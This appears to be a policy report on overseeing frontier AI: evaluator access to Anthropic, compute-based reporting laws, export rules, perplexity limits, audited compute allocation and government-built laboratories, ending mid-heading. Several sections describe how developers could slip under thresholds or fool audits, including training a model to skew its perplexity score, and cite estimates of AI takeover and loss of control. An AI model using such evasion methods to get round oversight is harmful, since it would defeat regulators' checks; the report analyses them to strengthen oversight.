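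Anthropic then gave evaluators much more access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic argues that evaluators need expertise and should not depend on the company financially or operationally. This arrangement is hard to reconcile with operational independence, but METR probably could not have seen the same material from outside.

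The new access led to a more worrying finding. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public can't check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

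METR's reviewers therefore lacked information at first, and later lacked permission to publish it. These reviews relied largely on Anthropic's own evidence, so they don't rule out compute as a limit on outside testers. A team that wanted to repeat an agent test 3,000 times would need access to many chips. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said of the METR arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports.

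A government body could have two advantages over METR. Parliament or Congress can give it a legal right to see a company's records, while METR has to negotiate. It can also act on evidence without publishing it, so companies have less reason to withhold information for fear of helping rivals. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies including Anthropic pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but a pledge to find a partner leaves the company a lot of say over who examines it and on what terms. If testers already have 5% of a machine like Isambard-AI, spending the next million pounds on people to examine company records, under a legal right to see them, would probably improve oversight of closed models more than spending it on chips.

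## Rules for seeing and limiting large private training runs

A government can test a model only if it knows the model exists, and companies don't have to disclose what they are training unless a law requires it. The first such laws mostly use training compute to decide which companies must report. Other rules restrict who may use large numbers of chips, and the newest proposals would restrict what companies use them for.

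### Why regulators start with compute

Chips are much easier to control than datasets, algorithms or trained models, which anyone can copy and send abroad in minutes. Sastry and colleagues identify four properties that make compute useful to regulators. A large training run is detectable, because it needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Chips are excludable, meaning a supplier can refuse to provide them, and computing power is quantifiable. Finally, a few companies dominate the supply chain, so a government can influence the whole industry through them. For example, only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

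These properties help with visibility, allocation and enforcement. For visibility, governments could require reports from developers and cloud companies, or keep an international register of AI chips. Allocation includes giving compute to useful projects and changing the overall pace of AI progress. The enforcement ideas are more drastic, such as physically limiting how many chips can connect to each other, or requiring several parties to approve a large run before it starts. The team warns that some of these ideas still need fundamental research, and its members disagree about which are desirable.

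Sastry and colleagues also admit that these controls carry serious risks. Monitoring could expose people's private data or a company's secrets, and a body that could switch off chips remotely would have power over every developer that used them. Better algorithms and hardware would gradually weaken the controls, and some dangerous models, such as specialised biological ones, need little compute. Strict rules also give companies and countries a reason to hide chips or build their own supply chains. Sastry and colleagues therefore want governments to leave small-scale computing alone, review the controls regularly and use them only for risks serious enough to justify acting in advance.

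### From a planned run to a notification

Suppose a company plans to train a dense model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. At roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, the run will take about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵, so the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the run will exceed the threshold. A company has to book chips and prepare data long before a run of this size, so it normally knows before training starts.

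The company can argue in its notification that the model is less risky than its size suggests. If the Commission disagrees, the company must evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. The company doesn't need permission to train the model, but the Commission can test it, restrict it or order the company to withdraw it from the EU market.

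Deciding whether to notify is harder when a developer's estimate falls just below the threshold. A developer that expects to use 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with an error of up to 30%, might actually use as much as 1.17 × 10²⁵ and cross the threshold, so a careful company would notify anyway.

### What the main laws require

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first threshold of this kind. Developers had to tell the US Commerce Department about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, including planned ones, and report how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, which partly addressed the worry about small but dangerous models. Owners of computing clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16 bits, also had to report each cluster's location and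 computing power.

The order gave officials information but no power to stop a run. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule that would have required quarterly reports. Since then, the federal government has imposed no general reporting requirement based on training compute, and states have filled part of the gap.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. A developer above the threshold must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and any that threaten imminent death or serious injury to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers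 with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state a summary of their risk assessments for models they use internally.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it to resemble California's law. The act allows only 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

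| Rule | Training threshold | What the authority learns, and when | What it can do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological models | Planned and current runs, security and test results | Collect reports | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | That a model will cross the threshold, within two weeks of the developer knowing | Demand information, test, fine, restrict or recall | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
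| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Published reports at release, incidents within 15 days, and regular summaries of internal risks | Seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Published safety plans, and incidents within 72 hours | Seek up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Due January 2027 |

Only the EU law still gives a government early notice of a training run. But it applies to developers that put models on the EU market, so a company might argue that the law doesn't cover a model that only its own staff use. California's summaries of risks from internal use fit that case better, but the state might not receive one until the model has been in use for months.

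### Checks on people who rent chips

A reporting law depends on companies coming forward. Cloud providers could help catch those that don't, because they know who rents large numbers of chips and for how long. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities, much as banks do, by collecting details such as names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses. The rule would also have required them to report foreign customers training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalised it when Trump revoked the order behind its AI provisions.

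Providers can do these checks without reading a customer's data. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites work showing that providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or only running one. But a customer could evade the checks by using a shell company or dividing its work among providers. The biggest developers also increasingly build their own data centres, which no outside provider monitors.

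The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. In November 2026 it adopted a stricter rule on remote access for Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, says the rule brings remote access closer into line with the limits on physical shipments (BIS 2026).

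The rule took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes, or to those companies' subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An H100 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

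The rule severely limits frontier training but leaves room for a good deal of research. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s running all year would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a Chinese company just under the threshold could train a model like Apertus in under nine months but would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

Linked data centres count together if they share work as one system, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing a customer's chips among connected buildings. It would be harder to prevent a customer from renting 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. That arrangement would be a poor way to train a large model but could work well for inference or many small experiments.

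Under the rule, data-centre operators need to know who ultimately owns each large client. Those already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster also report that exports to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, now need licences because of the risk of diversion, with an exemption for US-headquartered buyers. This form of enforcement gives the government little visibility, since it can deny chips to a class of customers without learning what anyone is training.

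### Four ways to stay under a threshold

Compute thresholds are based on the assumption that more training compute means a more capable model. That is true on average, but the relationship changes over time and developers can weaken it on purpose.

More efficient training lets a company get the same abilities from less compute. If the compute needed for a given level of ability fell threefold each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP now would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three, which is below every general threshold in the table. This is already a problem. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. If so, California's duty to publish a report with each new frontier model didn't apply to them.

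Distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers, is harder to count. If a 70-billion-parameter student is trained on 2 trillion tokens generated by a teacher with 200 billion active parameters, the training takes about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP and generating the text takes another 8 × 10²³. Even if the law counts both, the total is less than a fifth of the EU threshold, although the student may gain many of the teacher's abilities. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, but a regulator would still have to find out where the training text came from.

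Reinforcement learning counts towards both the EU and California thresholds, but its size is harder to plan because a developer may keep going as long as the model improves. The model generates many attempts at each task, and training rewards the good ones. For a 100-billion-parameter model, generating and learning from 10 trillion tokens of attempts would add about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A model could start below the threshold and cross it months after the main run, so a single estimate at the start isn't enough.

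Training thresholds don't count compute used at inference. A company can get better results from a finished model, without changing its weights, by running it for longer or having many copies work on the same problem. With 10²⁵ FLOP of inference compute, a 100-billion-parameter model could produce about 50 trillion tokens.

### Using the threshold only as a filter

Supporters of thresholds reasonably answer these cases by saying that a threshold only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, not measure how dangerous they are. Officials can then rely on tests. Compute suits this purpose because a company can estimate it before training, when there is nothing to test yet, and because university projects and small businesses rarely use enough to be affected.

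A government can set a compute threshold low if the first duty it triggers is light, because a company loses little by sending an unnecessary notification. But a model below the threshold gets no closer look unless the rules provide another way to cover it. In the EU, the Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using evidence such as the model's abilities and number of users. In California, a developer whose models are all below 10²⁶ operations has no duties under SB 53, however capable those models are. The state's technology department must recommend changes to the definitions each year, but only the legislature can make them.

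Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would help for a year or two, until more efficient training made it outdated again, but it would also cover more developers of ordinary models. A better fix is to look at the company as well as the model. A developer that spends billions of dollars on AI research probably has something worth examining even if its latest training run was small. The EU can do some of this through its power to designate models, but officials first need to know about the model.

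### Perplexity as a different yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed measuring how well a model predicts text instead of how much compute it took to train. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most new abilities come from better prediction. After the first stage of training (pretraining), the developer shows the model text it has never seen and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

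log-perplexity = −average of ln(probability of the correct next token)

A lower pretraining loss is better. At a loss of 0.70, the model gives the correct token a probability of about 50%, on a geometric average. The measure accounts for better algorithms, because two companies with equally good predictors get the same score even if one used a tenth of the compute.

Pachocki published OpenAI's own log-perplexity scores and proposed "common limits" that no developer would cross until researchers had better ways to understand and monitor AI behaviour. He expected further transformative abilities to appear at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he didn't know which ones. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the scores had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since. A developer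 would take about 11 months to cross that range at the earlier rate, but less than seven weeks at the recent one. Any agreement would need to be in place well before a model reached that range.

OpenAI's leaders soon backed the broader idea. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to agree on a series of limits, with safeguards required before each step up.

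Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but saw serious drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, and companies can manipulate the measurement. A limit would also encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems.

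OpenAI's history supports the first objection. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, also had similar pretraining losses. A limit on pretraining loss set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025.

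A limit on large training runs could at most halve the speed of progress, if the leading private models follow the pattern Ivanov found in open-weight ones. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models with similar perplexity and found that their capability scores rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The true effect of a limit would probably be smaller, because companies would put more effort into the kinds of progress it didn't block.

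The problem of comparing companies is easier to solve. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) explains that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which makes each token easier to predict and the scores look better. Measuring the loss per character on the same text would remove most of this difference. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) expect that a third party could make a shared dataset fairly easily.

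Larsen and colleagues worry more about cheating. A company could train a capable model never to write the letter Z. The model would then give any Z in the test text a probability of zero, which would make its perplexity infinite. Auditors would spot that trick, but subtler versions might be hard to distinguish from legitimate changes in training. Companies could also keep inventing better methods while the limit was in place and use them all at once when it ended. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit because they think some delay is better than none and others could improve the rules later.

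Perplexity is a better guide to a model's abilities than compute, but much harder to check from outside. Chips and power lines are visible, and a cloud provider knows how many hours it sold. To check perplexity, an official needs the model itself, or records the company can't easily falsify. The company can also only forecast the score before a run, and learns the exact figure as the run proceeds. Perplexity could therefore replace compute more easily as the measure for a limit than as the trigger for a first notification.

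### Limiting how companies divide their compute

Compute thresholds and perplexity limits both apply to individual models. Another group of proposals would limit how much of its compute a company can use to improve its next models. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) traces the debate to an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Pacing here means delaying the point at which AI reaches a given level of ability.

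In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured so far to research on aligning superintelligent AI, to be used over four years. It disbanded the team responsible less than a year later, and outsiders had no way to check how much compute the team had received. The forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) suggests that companies commit now to giving safety a quarter of their compute once AI reaches a set level of ability. Without an audit, outsiders couldn't check whether companies kept that promise either.

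The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, wants companies to set up the audit first. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly all limits on AI research depend on it, because a company could otherwise do the banned work on unmonitored chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how the audit could work. A company would log every job on its chips, including who started it, which model and data it used, and how many GPU-hours it took. Staff and AI tools would then sort the jobs into categories. The company might publish the totals every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

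The table shows their example of a company's compute before and after a limit.

| Use of compute | Without a limit | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Research that makes models more capable | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Systems that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle chips | 7% | 7% |

In a post, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a stricter cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They call this estimate rough and think a year probably wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the time to put a more lasting agreement in place.

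A California bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act (SB 27), would cap by law the percentage of their compute that some developers can use for frontier AI research. State senator Josh Becker introduced it on 8 December 2026. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it would cover developers that spent more than $1 billion on this research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The cap would start in April 2027 and apply to experiments and AI agents as well as training. Developers would also have to wait for a set period before using a new model to automate frontier AI research. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors.

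This design handles several of the hard cases better than a threshold for each model does. It counts reinforcement learning, distillation and the inference used by research agents as research compute. More efficient training remains a problem, since the same 20% would produce more progress each year.

### Who should give up compute for safety

If a company has to do more safety research, the chips must come from either its customers or its capability research. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model of this choice. In the model, a single company starts by giving 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. At full speed, its AI goes from automating coding to outperforming the top human experts in 18 months.

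Capability grows with the square root of research compute. Halving the research share therefore cuts the speed to about 71%, and because total compute keeps growing, the company finishes only 4.1 months late. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger:

danger per month = (risk from the current level of ability + risk from the latest advances) × e^(−safety knowledge)

In Gan's model, a regulator tries to minimise total danger while limiting how much service customers lose and how long each advance is delayed. Gan takes the risk figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which puts the chance of losing control of AI at 75% if development proceeds at full speed. The 75% is an input to the model, so the results aren't evidence for it.

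Taking chips from capability research slows AI down, while taking them from customers does not. Slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also delays better products and the point when research chips can be used to serve customers. Gan finds that the choice depends mainly on this last delay. If customers could use more than 63.5% of the company's compute after the research race ends, taking chips from customers sacrifices less. Otherwise, some chips should come from capability research too.

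In the main case, customers give up 11.5% of their services over the 18 months to make room for extra safety work. The company does most of that work early, when the knowledge can protect against more of the later danger. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower. In both cases, the danger summed over time roughly halves. The best rule tested that also slowed capability research lowered the chance of catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point.

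The assumed starting shares of compute may be wrong, though. If capability research takes more than 64% of compute, it becomes better to take compute from that research than from customers, even if customers could use every chip that slowing it frees. Gan calculates from one frontier company's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. The paper's full range for Anthropic puts customers' share at no more than 27–38%. At 38%, the remainder would be 62%, just below the threshold. Recent accounts therefore cast doubt on an assumption behind the main result, that the compute should come from customers. The case for doing safety work early depends less on that assumption.

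### Telling safety research from capability research

Gan's model assumes that the regulator can see how a company uses its compute and enforce the shares. An auditor could probably distinguish training from serving customers, but would struggle to separate the two kinds of research. For example, training a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it safer, because it is less likely to do something its user didn't want, but also makes it a better product. The chips, the code and much of the data would look the same whichever purpose the team had.

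Dean and Larsen would count a project as capability research if it improved abilities at all, even if it also improved safety. That prevents the easiest form of relabelling, but it would put a lot of useful safety work under the cap. They concede that they can't define the line precisely and that there are many edge cases. Auditors could check perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the non-capability category. If a tenth of that category's compute were mislabelled, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 96% of the time. The auditor would still have to recognise it, which requires knowing the field about as well as the company's own researchers do.

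Customer work can't be perfectly separated from research either. A company can train its next model on conversations with customers, so some of the compute that served them also advances its research. Some customers pay for their conversations not to be stored, which leaves auditors no transcripts to read. A company could also pay another firm to do research on chips outside the audit.

Dean and Larsen think that their basic method would fail if companies seriously tried to cheat, but that extra checks could keep the error to about 6%. If they mean percentage points, a company that reported using 15% of its compute for capability research might actually be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allowed. Even 21% could be a large cut from 66%, so an imperfect audit would be accurate enough to enforce a large cut but not a small one.

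Gan finds that a regulator loses little by fixing the shares of compute before it knows how well safety research works, unless that research also advances capability. In that case, learning how much safety and capability research overlap changes which divisions of compute the regulator can accept. A law with fixed percentages would therefore need a way to revise them as auditors learned what the supposed safety projects had produced.

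## Proposals for governments to train the most capable models themselves

An auditor who has never trained a large model will struggle to judge what a company's researchers are doing with their chips. This is one reason some people want governments to train frontier models themselves. Others hope to depend less on American companies or to gain a military advantage. Public debate tends to mix up four proposals that would give governments very different amounts of control.

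| Proposal | What it would produce | Who would control the results | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National public model | A model trained on public machines, usually open-weight | The team that trains it, until release | Switzerland has one |
| International laboratory ("CERN for AI") | Research and models from shared staff and machines | Member governments | A small European version is due to open in 2027 |
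| Allied partnership with companies | Frontier models for the United States and its allies | Mainly the US government | Proposal only |
| State-owned compute reserve | Chips ready for government use | The government owns the chips, but companies may own the models | OpenAI has urged Congress to act |

### Public models

"Public AI" is a loose name for models that public bodies pay for and anyone can use. One example is Apertus, which a Swiss group built with perhaps €12 million of computing time. Garrido-Merchán gives an earlier example, the BigScience workshop, whose members trained an openly licensed language model on a public supercomputer.

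The EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which EUROPA won, is more ambitious. *Comissão Europeia lança Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, an announcement from Portugal's science funding agency, FCT, promises technical conditions comparable to those behind the world's most advanced models.

That is a large exaggeration. *CERN for AI*, a 2024 report from the think tank International Center for Future Generations, counted about 32,000 AI chips in EuroHPC's machines, and JUPITER has since added about 24,000. Even if all of them were as fast as JUPITER's, EUROPA's share of up to 2.5% would perform only about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation, about a sixth of the upper limit Anthropic gave for most of its 2026 models. EUROPA may well produce a useful model, but probably not one of the most capable.

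### A European laboratory modelled on CERN

CERN is a physics laboratory near Geneva, where European countries share particle accelerators that few of them could afford alone. The think tank, now called the Centre for Future Generations, wants Europe to share a laboratory for AI in the same way. The laboratory would run three to ten research programmes on approaches that companies neglect, such as systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. The think tank doesn't want it to copy American companies, which have more experience and better machines. Companies also tend to follow similar strategies, so a flaw in one approach could affect them all.

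The laboratory would still need a machine close to the frontier. The 2024 report proposes 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", on no more than five linked campuses. Each contains two AI processors and can perform about 5,000 trillion FLOP per second at 16 bits. Together, the superchips would be about 185 times as fast as Isambard-AI and roughly three-quarters as fast as Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's planned Colossus 2. At 40% utilisation, they could repeat the largest known training run in about two weeks.

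The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* (2025) proposes a laboratory in which a board of political representatives from the member countries would set the strategy and directors would make daily decisions. Two groups of independent experts would advise the board, one on whether the work still served the laboratory's mission and the other on building and releasing larger models. Companies could contribute money and advice but would have no vote. The founders would include EU countries, the UK, Switzerland and Canada.

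Access to the laboratory's models would depend on how dangerous they were. The laboratory would publish the weights of its early models. If later ones could help people carry out cyberattacks or design pathogens, it would license the weights only to approved companies. It would keep the most dangerous models on its own computers and let customers send requests to them. The plan is sensible, but the laboratory would have to recognise a dangerous model before publishing it.

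The European Commission has applied the CERN comparison to a much smaller project, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), which began with a €107 million pilot, according to ERA Portal Austria (2025). Max Reddel argues in the Centre for Future Generations' *The RAISE trilemma* that the Commission's plan tries to do too many things at once and should choose between giving academics compute, funding risky projects and building a frontier laboratory. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Mistral, Google DeepMind and others have since promised contributions, which can include models, computing and training. RAISE therefore looks more like the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) than like CERN.

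The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which seven countries launched in Paris on 2 December 2026, is closer to the original idea. The French presidency's press release, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), calls it a "landmark public-private venture". Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) describes a non-profit laboratory that combines public computing time with €800 million of private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and says work is expected to begin in the second quarter of 2027.

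EFAI would get 100 million GPU-hours a year, according to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), a summary that AI agents wrote and no person checked before publication. If these are H100-hours, they equal about 11,400 chips running all year, or roughly a hundredth of the computing power in the think tank's design. At 40% utilisation, they would provide 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough to train one model as large as most of Anthropic's, but only if EFAI gave up nearly all its other experiments that year. EFAI plans to study new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world, which is a better use of the hours than one attempt to catch up.

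### An American-led partnership with companies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed that the US government, its democratic allies and leading Western AI companies build frontier models together. The allies might include the UK, France, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. Belfield expected a leading training run to cost $10–100 billion within a decade, and the computer it runs on to cost about ten times as much. Only a few companies and governments could pay that much, so sharing the cost would give allies a role they couldn't afford alone.

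The partnership would grow in five steps:

1. The governments agree on funding and a site, and promise to buy AI chips that manufacturers are still developing, because companies have already ordered the current ones.
2. The partnership builds a machine and trains a frontier model, with safety tests before, during and after the run.
3. If the pilot succeeds, the members pay for a larger machine and another model, probably every one to two years.
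4. Chip makers sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. Private developers can join it or make smaller models.
5. The partnership lets rivals such as China verify some of its activities, but doesn't admit them as members.

Belfield mainly compares the proposal to the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads and in which allies pay for different levels of access. Belfield acknowledges that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending. Under the proposal, the US government would probably make the final decisions and guard the machine, while allies could object or leave. Members would use the models remotely or, if security allowed, let licensed organisations in their own countries run copies.

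The allies would have some bargaining power because the United States needs Dutch chip-making machines and Taiwanese factories. They could threaten to build a rival laboratory without the Americans, but Belfield doubts that East Asian countries would risk losing American military protection.

Belfield ranks the partnership against a private project and a purely national one on seven qualities. The partnership ranks first on five, including safety and legitimacy. A national project ranks first on security, and a private one ranks first on feasibility, where the partnership ranks last. These rankings are one researcher's judgement, and the partnership's high ranking on legitimacy is hard to reconcile with a single government making the final decisions.

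The proposal also depends on frontier models needing ever larger training runs. Belfield says the case would be much weaker if better algorithms or other advances broke that pattern. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP suggests the pattern has partly broken. A government could spend about €140 million to rent enough chips for a run of that size. It would need a large partnership mainly to pay for experiments, staff and the machines that serve users.

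### A reserve of compute that the government owns

In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief raised the possibility of federal support for AI computing infrastructure. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on X on 6 November that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres, but that he thought governments could build and own computing reserves for strategic uses. CIOL's *Let the market decide* reproduces the post. Free Malaysia Today's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure* (2025) quotes him as calling this a "strategic national reserve of computing power".

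Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) compares federal support for AI data centres to the building of American railways in the 19th century, when the public took on much of the risk and private companies kept the rewards. A government-owned reserve of chips would avoid part of that problem, since the public would at least own them.

OpenAI returned to the idea six months later, when its global affairs chief wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress on 26 May (Lehane, 2026). The letter asks for "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, energy and technical staff under government control. It does not specify how large this supply should be or what it would cost. It gives the example of Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where researchers used OpenAI's o3 model for national security work.

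Lehane's proposal is mainly about running models, not training them. The government would own the chips, but OpenAI or a competitor would own the model, and OpenAI would probably gain a large customer. With a reserve big enough for frontier training, the government could become a developer, but only if it also hired people to build models.

Lehane compares the reserve to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the US government's emergency oil supply. Unlike oil, which stays useful for decades, AI chips become outdated quickly, so leaving them idle until an emergency would waste most of their value. It makes more sense to let researchers use the chips and interrupt their work when necessary, as the UK plans to do with its AI Research Resource (AIRR).

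### What a frontier laboratory would cost

The Centre for Future Generations published enough detail about its proposed European laboratory, CERN for AI, to allow a check of its cost. The table compares the Centre's 2024 estimate for three years with a newer one. The newer capital cost is based on OpenAI (2025), which planned to invest over $400 billion in nearly 7 gigawatts of data centres, or about $57 billion per gigawatt. The laboratory would need 470 megawatts for computing, or 588 with cooling and other equipment. The cost range covers both power figures and assumes an exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro.

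| Cost over three years | 2024 estimate | Newer estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, networking and buildings | €24.5 billion | €23.3–29.2 billion |
| Electricity | €1.5 billion | €0.9–2.9 billion |
| 3,000 staff at €500,000 a year | €4.5 billion | €4.5 billion |
| Other operations | €1 billion | €1 billion |
| Total | €31.5 billion | €29.7–37.6 billion |

The electricity range assumes prices from 7 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, the think tank's figure, to 20 British pence. At the think tank's own price, electricity would cost €0.9 billion, not the €1.5 billion it estimated, but the difference hardly affects the total. Chip prices may also have changed since OpenAI gave its figures in October 2025. The original estimate still looks reasonable overall.

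The middle of the newer range, about €34 billion, is close to what Anthropic would spend on compute and infrastructure in one year at its late-2026 rate, and much more than governments have committed.

| Commitment | Amount | Share of €34 billion |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE pilot | €107 million | 0.3% |
| EFAI, including private money | Over €1 billion | 3% |
| Expansion of AIRR | Over £1 billion | 3% |
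| AI for US spy agencies | $9 billion | 23% |
| EU gigafactory fund | €20 billion | 59% |

The $9 billion figure comes from a May 2026 news report that Lehane cites, whose headline says the White House approved the money to help spy agencies catch up on AI. Only the gigafactories are near the right size, but private investors would pay for most of them. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) reports that the EU began seeking bids only in July.

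A government would also have to keep paying, because a frontier laboratory funded by a single budget vote could soon fall behind. If the hardware cost of the leading machine kept growing at the rate Pilz and colleagues found, the laboratory would need a machine about seven times as expensive after three years to stay at the frontier.

### Whether building models would improve oversight

The Centre for Future Generations argues that the EU will struggle to shape AI if it remains "on the outside looking in". A government with its own frontier laboratory might oversee companies better because it would employ people who can build the models, learn things that companies don't publish, and have an alternative to their products.

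Skilled staff are probably the biggest benefit. Someone who has run a large training job knows which records a company should have and which explanations for a strange result are plausible. But the people who build the government's models may not want to become inspectors, and companies can offer the best of them millions in shares.

A government can also gain much of this knowledge more cheaply. AISI researchers gained some of it by helping to train the small models in *Deep Ignorance*, and METR gained some by placing staff in Anthropic's offices. Building a frontier model would add experience of problems that appear only in the largest training runs or the most capable models, but it would not replace access to a company's records.

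The benefit of having an alternative depends on how good the government's model is. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) shows that relying on a foreign company can mean waiting for access. A government with a comparable model could keep working during such a wait, and could restrict an unsafe commercial model while public services used its own. A much weaker model might be enough for drafting letters, but not for finding software flaws before attackers do.

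No government is known to have trained a frontier model, so all three benefits are still untested. If the aim is only to improve oversight, €34 billion is a very expensive way to do it. A testing body could employ 1,000 people for three years, at the same €500,000 per person per year, for less than 5% of that sum.

### Adding a competitor and concentrating power

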